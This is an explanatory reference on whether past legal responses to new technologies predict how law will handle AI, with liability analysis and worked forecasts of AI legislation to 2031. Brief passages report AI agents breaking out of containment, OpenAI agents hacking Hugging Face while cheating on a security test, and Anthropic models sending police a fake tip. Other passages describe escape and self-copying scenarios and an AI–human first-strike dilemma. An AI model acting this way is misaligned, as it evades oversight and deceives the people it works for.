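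The evidence so far favours the second view on the strict definition. On the broad definition, the frontier statutes and the EU's AI Act already count as structural rewrites, but the courts have given no sign that copyright or accident law needs one. Congress wrote most of the historical statutes that scored 2 or 3, whereas the American score of 3 for AI comes entirely from state laws, which Congress could still override.

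## Do past technologies tell us anything about advanced AI?

American courts have so far decided AI cases under old rules, and some officials would like that to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. History offers them an argument from precedent:

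- People also called earlier technologies unprecedented.
- The law mostly kept its structure anyway.
- AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter to law.
- So the law will probably keep its structure this time.

The claim about earlier alarms is almost bound to be true of the 22 historical pairs, because a technology was counted only if someone had complained that the law could not cope with it. The claim shows that alarm is weak evidence of a coming rewrite, but not that the present alarm is false. Whether the law "mostly" kept its structure depends on how a rewrite is defined. The estimated rate of rewriting was 21% under the strict definition and 46% under the broad one, which barely supports "mostly". The rest of the argument depends on how closely AI resembles the earlier technologies.

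### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a detailed case that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they added that they don't mean mundane or predictable either.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a new AI method from building products with it and from putting those products to use, which is much slower. A company can release a model overnight, but a hospital still has to find out where the model fails, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. Electricity didn't raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades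 too. In August 2024, more than two years ago, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They also expect people to stay in control of AI through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. They conclude that past technologies are "sufficiently similar" for established patterns to apply to AI, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

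If they are right, courts and legislatures will handle AI one dispute at a time, as they did the car. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation sector by sector, so their essay doesn't support leaving the law alone. They praise the 2016 federal rules for small drones, which settled what operators could do and led to rapid growth. Aviation is a normal technology in their sense, and it got its own federal regulator. Their view therefore supports the conclusion much more strongly on the strict definition than on the broad one.

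The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the phrase rightly puts the burden of proof on people who say AI is unlike anything before it. Three months later he urged the Senate to make AI developers strictly liable, so he evidently sees no conflict between calling AI normal and changing the law. *AI is not a normal technology*, by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), answers that the burden has shifted because nobody has explained what AI will be unable to learn. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that wouldn't prove AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically right, but gradual effects would still give the law more time.

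Recent events have also weakened the case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues said they would panic at signs such as AI agents breaking out of containment, hacking websites together and solving famous problems in mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) he points out that these things have now happened. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the risks would come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and that badly behaved systems would fail early tests before anyone trusted them with anything important. But slow adoption gives little protection against harm that starts in the laboratory, and AI systems have since caused trouble during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test, as Farrar (2026) recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the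 Acts of AI Systems?*. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police, also during testing.

### Acting without a human decision

A piano roll or a video recorder did what its owner set it to do, so a court could look at the owner's intentions, but an AI agent can choose its own steps. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that liability in free speech, copyright and criminal law often depends on intention. Current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so using one might give a company immunity. Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil has warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law could leave nobody responsible.

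The chain of decisions can also be very long. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard, describes a case in which a person gives an agent one task, the agent divides it among thousands of other agents, and no human can easily reconstruct what happened.

The best reply is that the law has long dealt with things that act on their own. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them, much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is like a Pomeranian, and the city remains responsible for its mistakes. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of people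 have copied and altered is like a fox, usually tolerable but hard to control.

Courts can reason in a similar way without the analogy to animals. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, treating them as an expression of Google's own business and rejecting the defence that users could check them (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Ordinary accident law has never required victims to prove intention, only a lack of reasonable care. A developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the strange way its agent injured someone. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility.

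This reply works for most AI in use today, but it has limits. Carelessness is not enough to convict someone of a crime that requires intent. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still hurts a stranger, negligence law leaves the stranger to bear the loss, a problem the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. Judges faced a similar problem with railways and decided against the victims. Some agents may also have no identifiable owner. The Harvard group compares dangerous systems of this kind to wolves, which medieval people simply tried to get rid of.

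### Objective standards and law-following AI

Ayres and Balkin would solve the problem of intention by judging AI's conduct against objective standards, which compare it with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant intended. In their abstract, they call the people who design, deploy and use AI "the real parties in interest", and they want those people held responsible for the risks they create.

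An objective standard would change defamation law, for example. An American public figure who sues a newspaper has to prove that the newspaper knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot that falsely says someone committed a crime. Under an objective standard, the court could consider whether the company behind the chatbot had taken reasonable precautions against false statements about real people.

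The proposal would score a 0 in negligence law, which already works this way. It would score a 1 where courts dropped an intention requirement they had created themselves, and a 2 where a legislature had to amend a criminal statute. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a different method with a similar result. Courts could treat some AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, after weighing a set of factors, without making the AI a legal person. This would also score a 1 if courts adopted it on their own.

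Both proposals decide who pays or faces punishment afterwards. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose changing how the agents themselves behave. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. They want agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal orders. A corrupt official today needs the help of subordinates, some of whom may refuse or report him. AI agents that obeyed every instruction would remove that obstacle.

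Older proposals for building law into machines relied on translating statutes into computer code, which only works for very precise rules. Current models can read a statute in ordinary English, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that they follow the main parts of constitutional and criminal law as written. The law would place these duties directly on the AI agents, without having to give them any rights in return.

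This would probably be a 3, because it would need a dedicated set of requirements and someone to test for compliance, while existing law stayed in force. It therefore counts as a structural rewrite on the broad definition, even though its purpose is to make AI obey existing law. It is hard to decide what an agent should do when the law is unclear. The judge in the Westlaw case reached opposite conclusions about the same copying, and an agent that refused whenever a lawyer might object would be of little use.

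### Faster than courts and legislatures

The median dispute in the historical table took seven years to resolve, and the one over wiretaps took four decades. An AI system can be obsolete long before a case about it ends. Ross Intelligence, for example, closed its legal search engine in 2021, more than five years before an appeals court ruled on how the company had trained it.

The main reply is Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between inventing a technology and using it. Most disputes reach court because people are using a technology, and habits and organisations change more slowly than AI models do. Broad standards such as reasonable care also don't need rewriting for each new model. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation is already too slow, even if AI spreads no faster than earlier technologies did.

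Rapid progress in AI is a good reason to doubt that existing law will work well, but it does not clearly make a rewrite more or less likely. If a court or legislature can't keep up, the old rule stays in place and scores a 0, which counts as absorption. Fast-moving AI could therefore leave old law formally intact but useless in practice, like the submarine treaties that states ignored in the Second World War. It could also frighten a legislature into acting quickly, as Congress did within a year of the ruling that broke the old radio law.

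### Harm too large to pay for

Damages are of little use when the harm exceeds everything the company and its insurers own, and of no use if no one survives to sue. Suing beforehand is difficult because American federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September 2026 that lawyers were wary of such suits.

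The record already includes a technology with very large potential harm, nuclear power, and its special liability scheme scored a 3. Harm on that scale is therefore a reason to expect new regulation on top of old law, but not in itself a reason to reject the comparison. Nuclear power is only one case, though, and a reactor stays where its owner built it, unlike an AI agent that escapes and copies itself.

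Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI, which acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled that out. They also argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on AI risk because it has no useful reference class.

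We can still use the 22 pairs despite that objection, but only to study how lawmakers respond to a feared technology, which is a separate question from how likely a disaster is. Every pair comes from a society whose legal system survived, since nobody could have compiled the record otherwise. The historical rates are therefore forecasts for a world in which AI causes no catastrophe on that scale, and we can't use them to estimate how likely that world is.

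### AI inside the legal system

Human judges and legislators decided how the law would treat aircraft and telephones, and those machines played no part in writing the decisions. AI can now draft a contract, a legal argument or a bill. If it takes over much of that work, it will change the process by which legal systems have absorbed new technologies.

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three bottlenecks that limit this change. First, rules against practising law without a licence can stop people from using what AI offers. Second, litigation is a contest, so when both sides get better tools, each may use them to do more. For example, digitisation could have made the exchange of documents before a trial cheaper, but lawyers used the mass of digital files to impose more work on their opponents. Third, human judges can read only so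 fast, even if AI writes the briefs more quickly.

These are strong reasons to expect the law to change slowly as long as people keep the present rules. But a legislature could repeal the licensing rules, and the speed of human judges would no longer be a limit if people decided to let machines judge. Curl and colleagues recognise that going faster than human judges would mean giving up adequate oversight, but some governments may accept that.

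Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that American law on due process, equal protection and the delegation of power was also built around human decision-makers, and that agencies' duty to give reasons for their actions is tied to human officials. A court could accept an AI's output as the agency's own reasons, which would be a 1, or insist that an official think the matter through, which would be a 0.

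AI might also help the law adapt, since officials could use it to draft amendments and find conflicts between statutes much more quickly. That would partly offset the problem of speed, but it would not remove the main obstacle in Congress, where bills seldom failed because of drafting.

### Interests and power of its own

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems now hold power themselves, by screening job applicants, deciding on loans and controlling what people read. They would treat such systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, though they don't claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person. They say lawmakers fall into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because each analogy captures only part of what AI does. A review called *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI.

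Corporations are an obvious precedent, since they are not human, can outlive their founders and hold enormous power, yet the law accommodated them by letting them own property and appear in court. But a corporation acts through people. Rajagopalan (2026), in a paper excerpted in *Governing agentic AI*, notes that for two thousand years the law's non-human persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have all had human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge. She concludes that making them legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more.

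The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that sufficiently capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue when someone harms them. Their main reason is human safety. They imagine a situation where AI systems' goals conflict with ours and each side would gain by disabling the other first.

In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 3 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace. But if AI systems can keep what they earn and courts enforce their contracts, the two sides can trade. If years of trade add 3 to the value of peace, peace is worth 6 to each side, more than the 5 from a surprise attack.

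The change makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 rather than 0. The AI would also have to believe that people would honour its rights, and trade would have to remain valuable to it as it grew more powerful. The proposal also conflicts with the Harvard group's approach, because an agent that earns its own money and answers to nobody is close to the group's description of a wolf.

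This proposal would be a 4 for legal personhood. Under the present rule, which some states have written into statute, AI systems can't hold rights, and that rule would no longer apply to the systems that qualified. The proposal would be a 2 at most for contract law, since the rules on making and breaking promises could stay as they are. None of the other proposals would replace an old rule so clearly.

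### Changes that the grades would miss

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, by Liu, Maas and colleagues, distinguishes three things that AI could do to law. Legal development is a change in the rules, including new interpretations and statutes. Displacement happens when technology takes over work that legal rules or officials used to do. Destruction happens when part of the legal order stops functioning.

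The five grades measure only development. Suppose the staff of a welfare office approve whatever a model recommends on every claim. The statute and the right of appeal are unchanged, so the grade is 0, even though the model is effectively making the decisions. If AI displaced much of the law, a table like the historical one could still show near-total absorption.

Liu and colleagues also object to dealing with AI one problem at a time. In 2019 Virginia banned pornographic deepfakes made without consent, and California and China then passed their own bans. Liu and colleagues think such laws respond more to publicity than to the severity of the harm, and treat symptoms. They want a general account of how AI disrupts law, because problems such as who is liable for a machine's actions come up in war, on the roads and elsewhere.

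The history of aviation is a reason for caution about this. Landowners' rights and pilots' licences needed different solutions, so a single law of the aeroplane would have needed separate rules for each. But the problem of intention recurs in hacking, copyright and defamation, and a general rule like the one Ayres and Balkin propose could save courts from solving it separately each time.

### Which AI does the record fit?

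The historical cases are informative about the AI systems of late 2026 because companies train and own nearly all of the important ones, courts can order those companies to pay, and human judges and legislators still make the law. AI does differ in its ability to act without instructions and its potential for very large harm, but these differences mainly point towards amended criminal statutes and new safety regimes, which would be 2s and 3s and are both common in the historical record.

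The record of past technologies is much less informative about AI that can do most human work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, but they write of what comes after that, "We do not know." The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* suggests that they may expect machines that can replace people in much of what people do, in which case "normal" is the wrong word. Theahura thinks the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities.

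Whether the legal record is a guide to AI depends less on what AI can do than on whether people still control it and make the law. AI could do most jobs while people still owned it, could switch it off and kept the power to judge and legislate. The economy would be transformed, and legislatures would have far more to deal with at once than they ever had with railways, but the institutions would be much the same as those that handled past disputes, so the base rates would be a rough guide. The base rates would be close to worthless if AI systems answered to no one or took over lawmaking, because in all 22 disputes courts could hold people or companies responsible, and people decided the outcome.

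## How can the record be turned into probabilities about AI law?

As long as people still control AI and make the law, the historical rates are a reasonable starting point for forecasts. To turn a rate into a probability, a forecaster has to write a question that somebody can later settle, find the matching rate, convert it to the period before the question's deadline, adjust it for evidence about the case, and average the result over different futures for AI. The probabilities in the worked examples are original to this reference, and several of the inputs are judgement calls that other people could reasonably make differently.

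### Writing a question that can be settled

A usable forecasting question names a jurisdiction, a rule, a grade and a deadline, because nobody could settle a bet on whether AI will "overturn the law". A good model is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, which had a deadline of January 1, 2026. For a "yes", Congress had to pass a bill with the president's signature or over his veto. The law had to mention AI explicitly and impose binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses. Executive orders, general privacy laws and research funding did not count.

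These exclusions mattered because Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which someone could have called a federal AI law. The question's background explained in advance that an act about publishing intimate images does not regulate AI systems themselves. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no qualifying law passed.

### From a yearly rate to a deadline

A dispute that took eight years to settle contributes eight pair-years to the record. Dividing the number of rewrites by the total pair-years gives λ, the yearly rate of rewrites among unresolved pairs. The chance of a rewrite within *T* years is then

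*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*)

where exp(−λ*T*) is the chance that no rewrite happens in that time. Simply multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years would eventually give more than 100%. The end of 2031 is about five years away, so *T* is 5.

| Part of the record | Pair-years | Strict definition: yearly rate, five-year chance | Broad definition: yearly rate, five-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole of every dispute | 408 | 1.0%, 5% | 2.5%, 12% |
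| First ten years of each dispute | 145 | 1.4%, 7% | 4.8%, 21% |

The second row is usually the better guide for AI, because AI disputes are young. The formula treats λ as constant, but on the broad definition the rate fell to about 1.1% a year once a dispute was more than ten years old. The formula also assumes the dispute stays open. Allowing for the chance that a court settles it under the old rule first lowers the 21% to about 19%.

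A bigger problem is that the strict rate for the first ten years is based on only two rewrites, those for radio and users' posts. If rewrites arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5% a year, or a 1% to 22% chance of a rewrite over five years.

### Evidence and scenarios

The next step is to adjust for what is known about the case. This is easier with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If evidence is twice as likely to turn up when the answer will be "yes" as when it will be "no", the odds double to 1 to 2, which is 33%. Pieces of evidence that share a cause shouldn't each get their own multiplier. For example, three similar bills in one month may all respond to the same incident.

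Finally, the forecaster averages over scenarios for AI progress. Under continuity, courts and legislatures keep dealing with AI at roughly their historical pace. Under rupture, very rapid progress or a disaster makes them act much faster, or in ways the record doesn't cover. Suppose a legal change has a 5% chance under continuity and a 40% chance under rupture, and the forecaster gives continuity a 70% probability and rupture 30%. The average is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. Rupture contributes 12 of those 15.5 points, and it is the scenario where the historical record is least useful. With equal weights, the average would be 22.5%.

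Published weights for these scenarios are hard to find. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, has asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. But a commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, so someone who answers 30% for rapid progress may not think it has a 30% chance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict, so the weight depends on whom one believes. The 30% weight for rupture in the worked examples is a guess.

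### Three forecasts to the end of 2031

| Input | Fair use factors still decide AI training cases | A no-fault scheme replaces lawsuits for AI injuries | The US requires a licence for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade that counts as "yes" | 0 or 1 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Historical record | 6 statutes in 65 pair-years (copyright) | 2 schemes in 234 pair-years (accidents) | 2 licensing laws in 145 pair-years (all fields, first ten years) |
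| Five-year base rate of "yes" | 63% | 4% | 7% |
| Adjustment to the odds | × 3 | ÷ 2 | × 5 |
| Chance under continuity | 84% | 2% | 26% |
| Chance under rupture | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Average, weighted 70/30 | 80% | 4.5% | 36% |
| Average, weighted 50/50 | 77% | 6% | 43% |

### Will courts still use the fair use factors?

The answer is "yes" if, on December 31, 2031, American courts still use the four existing factors to decide whether a company may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. It is "no" if Congress has passed a statute that decides the matter instead, for example by creating a compulsory licence. A change in how courts weigh the factors, such as a ruling that accepts the market dilution theory, would still count as "yes".

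The base rate comes from the seven copyright pairs. Congress legislated in six of them, all except video recorders, at a rate of 9.2% a year while the disputes lasted. That gives a 37% chance of a statute within five years. The 37% figure probably overstates the danger to fair use, because a new statute can leave the fair use factors in place. Courts kept applying them to photocopying after Congress wrote its exception for libraries.

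Two pieces of evidence favour the old rule. Congress now overrides courts less often than it did when it passed most of those statutes, and some of the copyright bills before it would leave fair use unchanged. For example, the CLEAR Act, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) announced in February, would require developers, before releasing a model, to file a summary of the copyrighted works used to train it, but developers who complied could still rely on fair use.

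On the other side, past copyright statutes often followed a bargain between industries, and a Supreme Court defeat would give AI developers a strong reason to seek one. Tripling the odds in favour of the factors seems about right. This adjustment matters most, because without it the final probability would be 65% instead of 80%.

### Will a no-fault scheme replace lawsuits?

Here the answer is "yes" if, by the deadline, a state or Congress enacts a scheme that pays people injured by AI without requiring proof of fault or a defect, and bars ordinary lawsuits over the injuries it covers. The scheme can be limited to one large group of injuries, such as those from self-driving cars.

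Cars scored 2 for the country as a whole, but a single state is enough here, and Massachusetts replaced lawsuits for minor injuries in 1970. Cars therefore count alongside workers' compensation, so two of the five accident disputes produced a qualifying scheme, one after 38 years and the other after 69. None did so in its first ten years, so this rate uses the full length of the disputes. The sample leaves out childhood vaccines, for which Congress created a no-fault fund in 1986 after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Including them would raise the rate.

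Recent proposals mostly rely on lawsuits, which a no-fault scheme would remove. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, one of the new bills in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That would make lawsuits easier to win. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, argued that insurance should complement clear accident liability, not replace it. A legislature that followed their advice would end up with something like compulsory car insurance, which is a 2. Trial lawyers would also fight any scheme that took away their cases. Together these are a reason to halve the odds of a no-fault scheme.

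The estimate depends mostly on what a legislature would do after a disaster. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, though medians of separate questions don't combine exactly. Most disasters would not lead to a no-fault fund, and the table puts the chance of one at 10% under rupture. Raising that to 30% would more than double the final estimate, from 4.5% to 10.5%.

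### Will the United States require a licence?

The answer to this question is "yes" if a federal statute or binding regulation makes it illegal to train or release a frontier model without the government's prior approval. A power to block releases would not count, because a company could still release a model unless officials stopped it.

In October, Conner (2026) described the administration's current practice as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. It is not formally one, because the June executive order behind it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing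 models in August but did not publish it. If the current practice counted as a licence, the answer would already be "yes", so the definition of a licence matters more than any of the numbers.

The two historical licensing laws cover aircraft and radio. Radio is an imperfect example because broadcasters had needed a licence of sorts since 1912. Nuclear reactors also needed a licence, but the nuclear pair in the table is about liability. Adding reactor licensing as a separate case would raise the five-year rate from 7% to about 10%.

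The evidence since then is strong. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before any release, and is the only one that clearly meets the definition. The SAFE draft has a Republican co-sponsor. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators, including the Republican majority leader, had been drafting a bill with a duty of care and a power to block releases. A licence could also come without a new statute. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act and export controls among the most promising existing powers.

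The administration has shown little interest in going that way. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). When the president's new AI task force first met in October, it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Hashim and colleagues write that it has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, which suggests that its position is changing. The forecast also runs almost three years past the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029.

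Multiplying the odds by five seems fair because most of the 22 disputes never had three bills and a working informal version of the new rule so early, though the usual advice is to distrust adjustments that large. Apart from the definition, the choice of historical class affects the final answer most. Starting from the 21% rate for all broad rewrites, with the same multiplier, would raise the answer from 36% to 58%.

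### Structured analogies

Counting gives every case in the class the same weight, so radio counts no more than the video recorder. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes weighting cases by their similarity to the target situation. Each expert lists similar past situations, rates how similar each one is, and notes which possible outcome it matches. Someone else then uses a fixed rule to derive the forecast from those answers, which makes it harder for the expert to steer the forecast towards a favourite conclusion.

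They tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide. Experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were right, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration did not improve accuracy. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) had earlier compared 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts and found that unaided experts did little better than novices.

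Suppose an expert on frontier licensing lists four analogies and rates their similarity out of 10: nuclear reactors (8), aircraft (7), commercial encryption (5) and websites that host users' posts (4). These ratings are invented. Reactors and aircraft came to require a licence, while most uses of encryption and such websites did not. The closest analogy therefore predicts a licence, and weighting all four by similarity gives a 63% chance of one (15 of 24 points). This is a forecast of how the dispute will eventually end, so it still needs the same conversion to a 2031 deadline. Experts also tend to remember the dramatic cases.

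The experiments are encouraging, but eight conflicts are a small test, and choosing among a few possible decisions is easier than predicting a statute years ahead. The best results also came from people with direct experience of their analogy. Forecasters today could have that experience with encryption or online copyright, but not with the Radio Act of 1927. Structured analogies are probably most useful as a check on counting, and forecasters should explain any large disagreement between the two.

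### What other forecasters have said

Forecasters have asked mostly about statutes and licences and very little about accident law or fair use. The closest thing to a track record is a question about whether the United States or California would require a licence to train large models before 2026, which neither did. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) stood at 10% in October 2024. Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, a play-money market on the same question, stood at 21% in June 2025, with half a year left.

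Forecasts with later deadlines are much higher. In November 2025, a related question listed on Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) gave a 25% chance of a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* gave a 44% chance of a license requirement, with a deadline of 2028. A related market gave a 39% chance of a clear liability framework for AI developers by the same deadline. Ordinary strict liability could count as such a framework, so this forecast is weak evidence about the chance of a no-fault scheme.

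The LEAP survey is the most careful of these. Its median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

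These numbers look inconsistent partly because the questions differ, but the formula can put them on the same timescale. A 25% chance over the 3.2 years of the Metaculus question implies a yearly rate of about 9%, or 36% over five years. If the Manifold deadline is the end of 2028, its 44% implies about two-thirds over five years. The worked estimate for a licence is also 36%, well below Manifold's figure. It matches the Metaculus figure, which covers a wider event but was forecast before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The LEAP answers point to a little over half for 2031, which is reasonable for an event that could happen in any of three jurisdictions and doesn't require a licensing system.

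Small prediction markets deserve less trust. On Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, traders gave a 69% chance of a law on AI safety requirements before 2029 but only 66% before 2030. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because a law that arrives before 2029 also arrives before 2030.

### Where these forecasts go wrong

A bill changes a grade only when it becomes law, though people often count bills as if they were law already. Until then, it is a reason to adjust the odds. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, but most bills on any subject die.

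A forecast without a deadline is almost impossible to get wrong. dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) opened a Metaculus question on whether the United States would impose export controls on generative AI software before 2026. The forecast was 18% in October 2025. The directive against Anthropic's models came in June 2026, more than five months after the deadline. Someone who had predicted export controls without giving a date could now claim to have been right, even though they would have lost a bet on the Metaculus question.

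A forecaster can also easily choose the reference class after reaching the conclusion. A supporter of licensing can cite aircraft, radio and reactors, which all needed a government licence, while an opponent can cite video recorders, online speech and electronic contracts, which did not. The best protection is to write down the class before looking at the outcomes. The three worked examples lack that protection because their classes come from a record whose grades were already known.

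A new statute doesn't prove that the old doctrine failed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which left negligence law in place. Showing that negligence law had failed would require evidence from lawsuits, such as victims who could not prove a claim or companies that could not pay.
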